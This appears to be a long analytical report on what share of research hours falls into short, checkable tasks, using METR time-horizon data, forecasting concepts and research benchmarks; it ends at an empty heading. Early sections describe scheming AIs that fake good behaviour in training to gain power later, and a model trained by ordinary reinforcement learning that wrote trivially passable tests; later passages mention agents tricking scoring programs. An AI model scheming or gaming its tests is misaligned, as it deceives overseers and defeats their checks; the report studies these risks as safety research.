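# How Much Research Work Fits into Short Tasks: Evidence from AI Time Horizons, Researchers' Hours and Research Benchmarks

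## The question and the different lengths of time it involves

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a code editor and a command line, that works through a job in many steps. Evaluators commonly rate agents by the length of the tasks they can finish, measured in human completion time, which is how long a skilled person with little prior context needs for the same task. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, popularized this measure with *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It found that the strongest agents at the time had a 50% chance of finishing tasks that take a person about 110 minutes.

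How much of a research job an agent with such a rating could do depends on how the job divides into tasks. One researcher might spend a forty-hour week on unrelated one-hour tasks, such as fixing a data loader, plotting a result or running a known test on a new model. Another might spend those hours in the middle of a two-year investigation, where each day's work makes sense only given what failed the month before. An agent that reliably finishes one-hour tasks could do nearly all of the first researcher's work that week, but perhaps very little of the second's.

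This report is about the short-horizon share, the fraction of research hours spent on short-horizon tasks. A short-horizon task is a bounded piece of work with a stated result that takes a person less than a stated time, such as 4 or 16 hours. The share matters most in AI R&D, the research and development of AI systems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them and analyzing the results.

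### Why the share matters

The share of research work that fits into short tasks matters partly for forecasting. If AI systems can do most AI research, each generation can help build the next, and progress may speed up. The share also matters for how safely that could happen, because some designs for safer AI confine a system to bounded tasks that a person then judges.

Joe Carlsmith makes the case for such systems in his report *Scheming AIs*. He defines a scheming AI as one that fakes good behavior during training in order to get power later, and he thinks training models to pursue long-term goals makes the motives for scheming more likely. He therefore asks whether safety research needs AIs with long-term goals, and he thinks much of it does not. Models could write papers under supervision over fairly short timescales, run short experiments, look for bugs in a codebase or attack a system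 to test its security.

Carlsmith extends the argument to long-term goals that the supervisor doesn't know how to reach. For example, someone might want to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, without knowing how. An AI that cares only about the reward for its next suggestion could still help them reach that goal, if they can recognize a good next step when they see one. Carlsmith grants that this approach may fail. Some tasks may be too hard to check, and developers may not have enough control over an AI's goals to keep them short-term. Someone could also turn the system into a long-term optimizer fairly easily, or rivals who train long-horizon systems directly could get further.

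Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman reach a similar view in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* by asking where AI will be most useful. They expect the vast majority of AI's power to come from systems with short-term goals. They count a piece of software or a scientific paper as a short-term product because people can evaluate it on its own merits, whereas nobody can assess a company's strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out. This seems only half right for scientific papers. A referee can judge the finished paper, but the decision to spend a year on its question looks much more like the company's strategy.

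Google DeepMind researchers have trained models along these lines. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to choose the action with the highest sum of immediate and expected future reward. The method that Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose drops the future rewards and puts an approval score in their place, so that the system maximizes

immediate reward + the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects.

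The overseer has to give that estimate without seeing how the action turned out, so training rewards only the foresight that the overseer can supply. In one of their experiments, a model wrote test cases for a coding problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy to pass. The model trained with the new method avoided this and did better on separate, high-quality tests. The drawback is that such a system will not learn excellent plans that its overseer cannot follow, and Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend the method for today's systems.

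How far designs like these could carry research depends on what share of research hours goes to short tasks that people can check. If the share is nine-tenths, a laboratory could confine its AI systems to those tasks and give up little. If it is one-fifth, people would have to do the other four-fifths themselves, and the laboratory would be strongly tempted to train long-horizon systems. (Whether a system that does only short tasks also has only short-range aims is a separate question.) The tasks must be checkable as well as short, and Carlsmith's later essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* points out that conceptual research is harder to evaluate than empirical research, because often people can test it only by thinking about it.

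### Horizon length and t-AGI

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, released a forecasting model with a post called *Draft report on AI timelines*. The model estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI able to transform the economy, and one of its most important inputs was "horizon length". Cotra explained the term in an interview, Filan's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021). An AI model of a given size needs a certain number of data points to learn from, but what counts as a data point is very uncertain. It could be a single word that a language model tries to predict, a ten-minute game of StarCraft that ends in a win or a loss, or an hour spent on a mathematics problem before looking up the answer. At the extreme, it could be an animal's whole life, with reproduction as the test.

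Horizon length is how long a model acts before it gets feedback on whether it succeeded. Other things equal, a model that gets feedback every hour needs 3,600 times as much computation per data point as one that gets it every second. Trainers can shorten the horizon by rewarding steps along the way. For example, they could reward a coffee-making robot for reaching the kitchen instead of waiting until the cup is full.

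Cotra's horizon length is the interval between training signals. A job that takes a person twenty hours can have a very short horizon if a test runs after every line of code. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, moved her forecast dates earlier, partly because training on short horizons might be enough.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, based the length of time on a person's work instead of the machine's training. In 2023 he proposed the term "t-AGI" for a system that beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each. A one-month AGI, for example, would beat most experts who have a month per task. METR drew on this when it picked one month, or about 167 working hours, as a milestone for its own measure. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, by the forecasters behind the AI 2027 scenario, quotes METR's two reasons.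 Ngo had written that a one-month AGI would surpass people at writing large applications and making new scientific discoveries, and a month is also roughly when a new employee starts to be worth the salary.

Current usage is closer to Ngo's than to Cotra's, and Cotra herself now uses "time horizon" in METR's sense, as in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. METR's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. It applies to one collection of tasks, whereas Ngo's *t* covers most cognitive tasks at once. METR (2026) warns that horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude.

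### One experiment, four lengths

Suppose a team wants to know whether removing duplicate documents from the training data makes a small language model better at answering questions. A skilled engineer new to the project would need six hours to write the filter, set up two training runs, test both models and write up the comparison. An agent does the same work in 40 minutes. In either case, the team waits a day for free machines and three more days for the training runs to finish, and a colleague checks the result on the fifth day. The team uses the result to decide whether to filter the data for its next large model. It has no reliable evidence that the decision was right until that model finishes training four months later.

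| Length | What it measures | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Human completion time | Work a skilled person with little context needs to do | 6 hours |
| Agent runtime | Time the AI itself works | 40 minutes |
| Calendar time | Start to finish, waiting included | 5 days |
| Feedback delay | From a decision to reliable evidence about it | 4 months |

The figures are invented, but the gaps between them are realistic. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, mostly because they take fewer actions. They often write code in one go and have less to look up. We therefore can't infer an agent's time horizon from news that it "worked for eight hours", which is only its runtime. Calendar time can also be much longer than runtime. About 1,000 agent runs should take METR roughly a day, but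 an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks because infrastructure breaks, tasks need fixing and people have to review suspicious runs for cheating.

How long a task takes a person depends on how well they already know its context. METR's timings come mostly from contractors who are new to the task, much as a new hire would be. The researcher who wrote the team's data pipeline might run the duplicate experiment in two hours and record two hours in a time diary. With a 4-hour limit, an analyst using the diary would count the task as short, although it takes six hours on METR's scale. Diaries of experienced researchers will therefore tend to overstate the short-horizon share unless the analyst corrects for context.

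The answer also depends on where one task stops and the next begins. METR treats 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Debugging a complex system is harder to divide, because each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed. Any project can be divided into short tasks if the pieces are small enough, but somebody has to choose the pieces, remember what the earlier ones showed and change the plan when one fails. The total should include those hours too.

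A task that takes a human a long time may give quick feedback, and a short task may give slow feedback. *Takes on Automating Alignment* (2026) describes models as especially good at long tasks with quick feedback. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts 50% time horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. At 90% reliability, it forecasts horizons more like hours or days.

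Conversely, a manager can choose between two research programs in an afternoon and wait a year to learn whether the choice was right. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) includes steering a body of research among the tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. An afternoon of such work falls within any of the usual time limits, but it is poorly suited to a system that depends on people judging each output soon after it appears.

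Some critics doubt that time measures difficulty at all. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, and *The “Length” of “Horizons”* asks in what sense Amundsen's feat was three-fifths as hard. The objection is a reason not to treat hours as a universal scale of ability. It matters less for the share, which concerns where researchers' hours go, but it does mean that an agent can handle one six-hour task much better than another.

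### Shares of tasks, hours and value

Take a project of ten tasks that total 100 hours: eight tasks of 1 hour each, one of 12 hours and one of 80.

| Limit | Share of tasks | Share of hours |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 hour | 80% | 8% |
| Up to 16 hours | 90% | 20% |

Both columns are correct, and a reader could mistake either for "the share of research that is short". A company that counts tasks could truthfully report that it had handed 80% of them to agents while its researchers still had 92 of their 100 hours of work left. The gap between the two columns is largest when task lengths are skewed, as they are here, where the median task takes one hour and the average task takes ten.

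The share of research value is harder to measure. Suppose one of the one-hour tasks is choosing which hypothesis the 80-hour investigation will test. If the researcher chooses badly, the 80 hours may yield nothing. That hour could matter more than all the other short tasks together, even though it would be only 1% of the time on a timesheet. Value is also hard to divide between tasks. If the final result needs both the choice and the investigation, losing either one loses everything, so the full value could be credited to each. Price is an imperfect measure of value. METR notes that on SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark of freelance software jobs, a job's price did not correlate with a model's success rate, and METR's author does not know why.

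### What each kind of evidence can supply

Timed tasks can yield a success curve, which plots an agent's predicted chance of success against the time people take to complete a task. Research benchmarks can add points to the curve where people have attempted the same tasks under time limits. The curve does not show how often tasks of each length come up in research. Studies of researchers' hours can provide that information if they record individual tasks and their lengths as well as broad activities such as "coding" or "meetings".

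If an agent succeeds on 90% of 1-hour tasks, 50% of 12-hour tasks and 10% of 80-hour tasks, it would complete, on average, 7.2 + 6 + 8 = 21.2 of the ten-task project's 100 hours of work. That is well above the 8% of hours in tasks of up to an hour, but 8 of the 21.2 hours come from a 10% chance of finishing the longest task. The calculation also assumes that every success is usable, although METR points out that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

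Company records show what work people have handed over to AI, but they usually count it in lines of code, changes or tasks, which must be converted before they can be compared with hours. Trials and surveys estimate the speed-up, or labor uplift, which is the factor by which AI multiplies the work a researcher gets done per hour. Chan and colleagues recommend tracking several such measures together because benchmark scores may not translate into productivity in real workplaces. They add that current benchmarks focus on software engineering and largely leave out choosing research ideas.

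Estimating a speed-up from a time horizon requires detailed records, such as screen recordings, of how long people spend prompting an agent, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code themselves. It is also hard to work out the share from a speed-up, because a researcher who gets twice as much done per hour may have handed over half the work entirely or may have halved the time every task takes, including 80-hour tasks.

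## Timed tasks and the length at which AI agents fail

The best-known success curves come from METR, which times people on a set of tasks and then runs AI agents on the same ones. The 50% horizon of the strongest agents rose from about an hour in March 2025 to about a work week in November 2026. The reliability of those figures depends on which tasks METR uses, how it determines how long each takes a person, and what kind of curve it fits.

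### How METR builds the curve

The tasks originally came from three collections. HCAST contains self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. RE-Bench contains seven harder problems in machine-learning research. METR wrote the third collection, 66 much shorter tasks, to include some that early models could complete. The first version of METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), used 170 tasks from these collections to test 13 models.

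AI research was a small part of this suite. RE-Bench supplied 7 of the 170 tasks, or about 4%. When METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January 2026, every added task came from HCAST, so RE-Bench's share fell to 3% at most. Some HCAST tasks also involve machine learning, but training a classifier to a stated accuracy, for example, is closer to engineering than to research.

Each task comes with instructions, a place to submit the answer and a program that scores it as a success or a failure. METR pays skilled contractors, with an average of about five years of relevant experience, to do the tasks as fast as they can. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a review by two Berkeley statisticians, reports that about four people typically attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs 2 hours and another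 needs 8, the human completion time is 4 hours. METR had no valid timings for 29% of the 228 tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's figure for those.

The agents get the same instructions, and METR launches six independent runs per task. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* reports about eight runs per task for the original measurements. If METR finds that an agent tricked the scoring program, it rescores that run.

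METR then fits a logistic curve, which predicts an agent's chance of success from the logarithm of human completion time. Because of the logarithm, going from 1 hour to 2 counts as the same step as going from 20 to 40. Written in terms of time itself, the curve is

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here S(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half for any β. The odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are (h/t)^β, so each doubling of task length divides the odds by 2^β.

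The 80% horizon follows from the same formula. Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives 1 + (t80/h)^β = 1.25, so (t80/h)^β = 1/4. Since h is t50, this means

t80/t50 = 4^(−1/β)

With β = 0.8, an agent's 80% horizon is about 0.18 times its 50% horizon, so an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has an 80% horizon of about 7 hours. On the same curve, its 98% horizon is under 20 minutes, though that figure is a long extrapolation. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

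A β near 0.8 fits some published figures. METR's original result for OpenAI's GPT-5, quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, which implies a β of about 0.81. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) assumed an average slope of roughly 0.6 to compare domains. If that is the slope per doubling of task length, β is about 0.87. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) uses METR's original data and estimates a steeper β of about 1.1 for GPT-5 and for OpenAI's o3. At that value, a 40-hour agent would have an 80% horizon of about 11 hours, so the 80% figure could be off by half or more.

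### What a 50% chance means

An agent with a 50% chance of success at a given task length might solve half the tasks every time, or every task half the time. METR's data lie between these extremes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 solved about a third of the tasks on every run, failed another third on every run, and had mixed results on the rest. Across all the models and tasks they studied, Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs of a model on the same task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. The figure would have been about 60% if runs had been independent, with a chance of success that depended only on the agent and the task's length.

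Running an agent again therefore helps less than one would expect from the 50% figure. If every attempt at a 40-hour task had an independent 50% chance of success, four attempts would produce at least one success 94% of the time. But if an agent always fails on a third of the tasks, it can complete no more than about two-thirds of them, however many attempts it gets.

The uneven difficulty also makes the 80% horizon ambiguous. Jonas Moss separates two meanings in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. One is the length at which an agent has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length. The other is the length at which it has an 80% chance of completing a randomly chosen task of that length. The second is shorter by about a factor of ten, because very hard tasks lower the average success rate by more than very easy ones raise it. The two horizons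 are the same at 50%.

Estimating how many hours of research an agent could complete requires the second meaning, since research contains hard tasks as well as average ones. Moss thinks METR's published figures are closer to the first meaning, while Nguyen and Fithian treat METR's curve as an estimate of the second. If Moss is right, the 7 hours calculated above is much too high for a random task.

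### From one hour to a work week

METR's first headline figure was a time horizon of about an hour for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Horizons then rose quickly, but the figures for individual models also changed when METR updated the tasks. For Time Horizon 1.1, released in January 2026, METR (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15, revised 53 and measured 14 models again. The table compares the horizons of five of these models, in minutes.

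| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | 95% interval under 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose 55%, though the model itself had not changed. The trend also became steeper, because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024. For the whole period since 2019, it stayed at about seven months. METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

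The suite soon became too easy for the best agents. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra, who now works at METR, didn't take the 12 hours literally. The top of the interval was more than twice the length of the suite's longest tasks, which took a person about 30 hours. When an agent succeeds on most of the long tasks, the estimate of the task length at which its success rate falls to 50% depends on a few results and on the assumed shape of the curve.

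Small choices in the analysis then began to matter. METR (2026) describes a mistake in the curve fitting. Correcting it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks.

Having only a few tasks in one range of lengths can also distort the curve at shorter lengths. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours, although METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. The model had failed on all six samples between two and four hours, most of them cybersecurity contests, and those failures pulled the whole curve down.

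To get past the ceiling, METR built a new suite with much longer tasks, up to about 200 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) described it in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on November 20, and estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months, with a 95% interval from 2.1 to 4.9. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If that refers to a 50% success rate, their time horizon is about 40 hours. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and she gave only a 20% chance to anything above about 40.

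The interval around the doubling time is wide. At the central estimate of 3.6 months, horizons grow about tenfold in a year. They grow between five- and sixfold at 4.9 months, the slow end of the interval, and more than fiftyfold at 2.1 months, the fast end. At the central rate, an agent with a 40-hour horizon today would reach 200 hours, the top of the new suite, in about eight months.

### How well anyone knows the human times

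Human completion times are least reliable for the longest tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 had 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, and METR had timed people on only 5 of them. The original suite had 14 such tasks, with people timed on 6. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the November suite are estimates. Cost is an obvious reason, since having four people attempt one 200-hour task would mean paying for 800 hours of work, and some of the four might fail.

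The contractors' lack of context probably makes the times too long for experienced staff. However, averaging only the successful attempts tends to make the times too short, since people who would have needed longest are more likely to give up. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses METR's data and finds that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between the people METR timed would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

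The doubling time changed much less, by under 10% in every version of that analysis. If every human time were double the true time, every horizon would also be doubled, but the doubling time would stay the same. Errors that grow with task length are more serious because they change the doubling time. Suppose people's guesses are accurate for tasks they put at 2 hours but double the true time for tasks they put at 40. A horizon that seemed to rise from 2 hours to 40 would really have risen from 2 to 20, so the measured trend would be too steep. ErnestScribbler notes that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would be a related bias, but we can't tell from the public data whether it did.

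For estimating how much research work fits into short tasks, the current 50% time horizon matters more than its trend. The published figures are consistent with a horizon of 20, 40 or 80 hours, and the research tasks an agent could probably finish now depend on which is correct.

The horizon also describes tasks that are cleaner than most paid work. Agents did worse on the messier tasks in METR's original suite, and their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic test. METR itself warns against using its chart to suggest that AI may soon replace many knowledge workers, though Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people often share it for that purpose. METR's 2025 comparison of domains found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. If that gap still held, an agent with a 40-hour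 horizon would have a horizon of 24 to 60 minutes on such work.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November suite includes some open-ended tasks that need judgment, and that agents did worse on them than on coding. OpenAI has found a similar gap between METR's original tasks and the work OpenAI employees give to agents.

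### Does an agent's risk of failure change as it works?

Agents could fail on long tasks because every extra hour of work brings another chance of a fatal mistake. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord observed that a very simple version of this idea fits METR's original data well. In his version, an agent has the same risk of failing in every minute of the task, counted in human time. Success then decays like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon is its half-life:

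S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with a half-life of 40 hours succeeds on half of 40-hour tasks, a quarter of 80-hour tasks and an eighth of 120-hour tasks. The table compares this with METR's logistic curve for the same 50% horizon, again using β = 0.8.

| Human completion time | Logistic curve | Constant risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95% | 98% |
| 4 hours | 86% | 93% |
| 16 hours | 68% | 76% |
| 40 hours | 50% | 50% |
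| 80 hours | 36% | 25% |
| 200 hours | 22% | 3% |

The two curves are hard to tell apart near the 50% horizon, where METR has plenty of useful data, but they differ by a factor of seven at 200 hours. Estimates of how much of a five-week investigation agents could finish therefore depend heavily on which curve is used.

Constant risk also implies that the 80% horizon is always 32% of the 50% horizon. GPT-5's original figures gave 18%, so its success rate fell earlier than constant risk predicts. Later analysts allowed the risk to change during a task and found that curves with falling risk fitted better. In February 2026 Ord gave up his earlier hypothesis and concluded that agents' failure rates systematically decline during a task. On that view, an agent that has got through the first ten hours of a task is less likely to fail in the eleventh hour than it was in the first.

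Zhao proved in November 2026 that the success curve cannot support this conclusion. The curve depends on both how risk changes within a task and how tasks differ from one another, and many combinations of the two produce exactly the same curve.

A made-up example shows the problem. Suppose that at every length, half the tasks suit an agent and half don't. Its half-life is 400 hours on the first kind and 4 hours on the second, and the risk of failure is constant within each task. Averaged over both kinds, the agent succeeds on 75% of 4-hour tasks, 62% of 8-hour tasks, 47% of 40-hour tasks and 44% of 80-hour tasks. Success drops by 13 points between 4 and 8 hours but by only 3 points between 40 and 80, because the agent already fails nearly all the unsuitable tasks at 40 hours and its success rate on them can barely fall further. An analyst who saw only the averages would wrongly conclude that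 the risk of failure falls as the agent works.

The proof applies to METR's curve in general. The risk of failure falls during a task if a parameter k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. In a standard family of models where tasks differ in difficulty, any k at least as large as β can produce a logistic curve with steepness β. With β = 0.8, the risk could therefore be falling, constant or rising. More data of the same kind would make the estimate of the curve more precise but would not narrow the choice among these three.

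Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the risk of failure changes as the task goes on. If the risk is constant within each task, two runs of a 10-hour task should both succeed as often as one run of a 20-hour task does. If the risk rises during a task, the matching single task should be shorter than 20 hours, and if it falls, longer.

Zhao applied this test to METR's records and found no model with clear evidence of falling risk. All five of the strongest models in the original data showed signs of rising risk, even when Zhao compared only runs launched at different times. The data from Time Horizon 1.1 are less clear. Nine of the ten strongest models showed signs of rising risk when Zhao used all the tasks, but none clearly did when he used only tasks that people had been timed on.

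Even the clearer result has two possible explanations. Mistakes may compound, so that an agent that goes slightly wrong early becomes more and more likely to fail. Or the longer tasks may be harder in ways that the time humans take doesn't fully reflect. METR never observes the same task at two lengths, so the test relies on the assumption that a 10-hour task behaves like the first ten hours of a longer one. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by stopping the same task at several points and running each version repeatedly.

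The answer would affect how much agents gain when people divide research into short tasks. Suppose a 40-hour project consists of ten 4-hour pieces, and a person can check each piece before the next begins. If the risk of failure is constant and the half-life is 40 hours, an agent finishes a piece 93% of the time. If it can retry failed pieces with the same odds, the whole project takes about eleven attempts on average. But if the agent fails mostly because it can't do particular pieces, retries won't help, and a person has to do those pieces or find a way around them. The unanimous runs suggest this kind of failure is common.

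Agents can handle only shorter tasks when they need to succeed consistently. Zhao cites an analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, who found that the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding on all four of four runs is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, that would be about 17 hours.

### Are equal steps in task length equal steps in ability?

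METR's chart spaces doublings of the time horizon evenly, and readers can easily mistake equal distances on the chart for equal amounts of progress. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a scale that measures AI capability in equal units, as degrees Celsius measure temperature. One more point on a benchmark could be a small improvement or an enormous one. He argues that claims such as "AI is improving exponentially" or "this model was a big leap" need a scale with equal units, and that every available measure is only related to capability.

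The objection also applies to time horizons. Although an hour is always an hour, the hours measure the length of the task, as with Shannon's five years and Amundsen's three. An agent that goes from 20-hour tasks to 40-hour tasks hasn't obviously improved by the same amount as one that goes from 1-hour tasks to 2-hour tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was from how often 26 AI models solved it, without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes were nearly equally difficult for the models. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of human time. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

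This supports Lewis for one stretch of the scale. It also shows that researchers can check how even the scale is, and that it was reasonably even above half an hour. Lewis could still reply that the test measures difficulty by the models' own failures, so "equal steps" means equal changes in their odds of success. The statisticians' data can't show whether those are also equal steps in capability. The statisticians also warn that the pattern may not continue beyond the 30 hours their tasks covered. Difficulty might level off again between 40 and 200 hours, or climb sharply.

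Many uses of the horizons are unaffected by the objection. "The length of task that agents finish half the time has doubled" is a claim about tasks, and it can be true without any scale of capability. The same goes for an estimate of how much research agents could do. But the objection seriously weakens arguments that infer acceleration or a slowdown in AI progress directly from the shape of METR's chart.

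### How much research has each length

Even a perfectly accurate success curve does not show how much of a researcher's time goes to tasks of each length. In Time Horizon 1.1, 14% of the tasks took 8 hours or more, but that share reflects which tasks METR had available. When METR released the suite, it wrote that the update had highlighted the importance of defining which distribution of tasks it wants to measure.

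Suppose two research teams use the same agent, which has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and β = 0.8. The first team spends 80% of its hours on 4-hour tasks and 20% on 200-hour investigations, and the second team does the reverse. If the agent succeeded on their tasks as often as on METR's tasks of the same length, it would complete tasks worth about 73% of the first team's hours and about 35% of the second's.

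## Benchmarks of AI research work

Those two percentages assume that agents succeed on research tasks as often as on METR's tasks of the same length. Several organizations have tested agents directly on research work, and their results suggest that the assumption is wrong for work that a program can't score. The tests range from timing code automatically to asking experts to judge a proposal.

### RE-Bench and the time allowed

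Wijk, Lin and colleagues at METR released *RE-Bench* in November 2024 to compare agents with experts. Each of its seven environments has a computer, some starting code and a score to improve. Participants have to:

- make a script that trains a language model run faster without changing its behavior
- write a fast low-level program for a calculation on a graphics chip
- repair a language model whose internal representations of words someone has scrambled
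- use small training runs to predict the best settings for a much larger one
- build a language model without some standard operations, such as division
- train GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to answer questions like a chatbot
- write prompts and supporting code that help GPT-3.5 solve programming-contest problems

These problems come from the engineering and experimental side of AI R&D. They require some invention, but participants don't have to choose a question or decide what would count as an answer.

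A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code, and 1 means matching METR's reference solution. METR had 61 experts make 71 eight-hour attempts. They improved on the starting code in 82% of attempts and matched or beat the reference solution in 24%.

The experts gained more from extra time than the agents did. With two hours per environment, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. Agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people, which helped most while the experts were still reading the code.

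The last comparison uses the best result from several separate attempts, so it isn't evidence about 32-hour projects. METR added up the hours spent on those attempts, and for people 32 hours meant four eight-hour attempts by different experts. Keeping only the best result also favors whichever expert happened to suit the problem.

The crossover near eight hours comes from comparing the average scores of AI agents and humans given the same amount of time, so it is not a time horizon either. METR's first headline horizon, for a newer model than those in the RE-Bench study, was only about an hour.

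By 2026 the old comparison was out of date. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described the enlarged suite that includes RE-Bench's problems as nearly saturated, meaning almost too easy to tell the best agents apart. In September, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a version of the NanoGPT Speedrun with a limited budget. In the original competition, people try to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance in the shortest time. The task is still research engineering with an automatic score, but it has no reference solution that caps progress.

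### PaperBench and partial credit

Replicating a published paper takes longer, and the result can't be summarized in a single number. *PaperBench*, which Starace, Jaffe and colleagues at OpenAI released in April 2025, tests whether agents can replicate 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference. The agent gets each paper but may not use its original code. It must write its own, which the graders then run on a fresh machine.

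The benchmark's designers worked with each paper's authors on a rubric, a tree that divides the replication into smaller and smaller parts. The 20 trees end in 8,316 requirements, or about 400 per paper. Each requirement is that the code implements part of the method, that an experiment ran, or that the results match the paper's. Requirements are marked pass or fail, and the score at every branch is a weighted average of the scores below it. Because an expert would need tens of hours to grade one attempt, a language model does most of the grading.

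Suppose a rubric gives weight 2 to writing the method, 1 to running the experiments and 1 to matching the results. An agent that satisfies 60% of the first part, 20% of the second and none of the third scores

(2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.2 + 1 × 0) / 4 = 35%

The agent has written some useful code but replicated none of the findings. A score of 35% therefore doesn't mean the agent can replicate 35% of papers or has saved 35% of the work.

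The best agent in the original tests, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21%. On three of the papers, people who held or were studying for doctorates in machine learning reached 41% after 48 hours of work, counting the best of three attempts, while OpenAI's o1 reached 27%. As on RE-Bench, the agent was ahead early on, and people overtook it after about a day. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, long before agents had horizons of a work week, so the 27% is a poor guide to what agents can do now.

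Replication also leaves out much of the original research, such as picking the question, finding a method that works and ruling out the ones that don't. A replicator can spend 48 hours on something that may have taken the original researchers a year, partly because the paper omits most of the dead ends. A perfect PaperBench score would show that an agent can carry out a research plan it has been given, which probably takes less than half of the hours behind a paper.

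AI agents can earn much of the partial credit on a benchmark while completing far fewer of its jobs. XLANG Lab's *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) tests agents on 108 computer jobs, such as filing an expense claim across several websites. The jobs include office and creative work as well as research, and the median job takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% of the partial credit but completed only 20.6% of the jobs. On the longest jobs, completion fell almost to zero while partial scores stayed high.

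Each job has about 27 checkpoints. If the agent had passed each one independently 54.8% of the time, it would have finished fewer than one job in a million. It finished a fifth, so its successes were concentrated in certain jobs, much as on the METR tasks where nearly all runs succeed or nearly all fail. But even an agent that passed 94% of the checkpoints would finish only about a fifth of the jobs if its passes were independent.

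OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a more recent score of 72.6% on the same benchmark, at about 40 minutes per job. If that is the share of jobs completed, agents have gone from finishing one in five to finishing nearly three in four. If it includes partial credit, the earlier score to compare it with is 54.8%, and agents might still leave more than half of the jobs unfinished.

### Code that passes its tests

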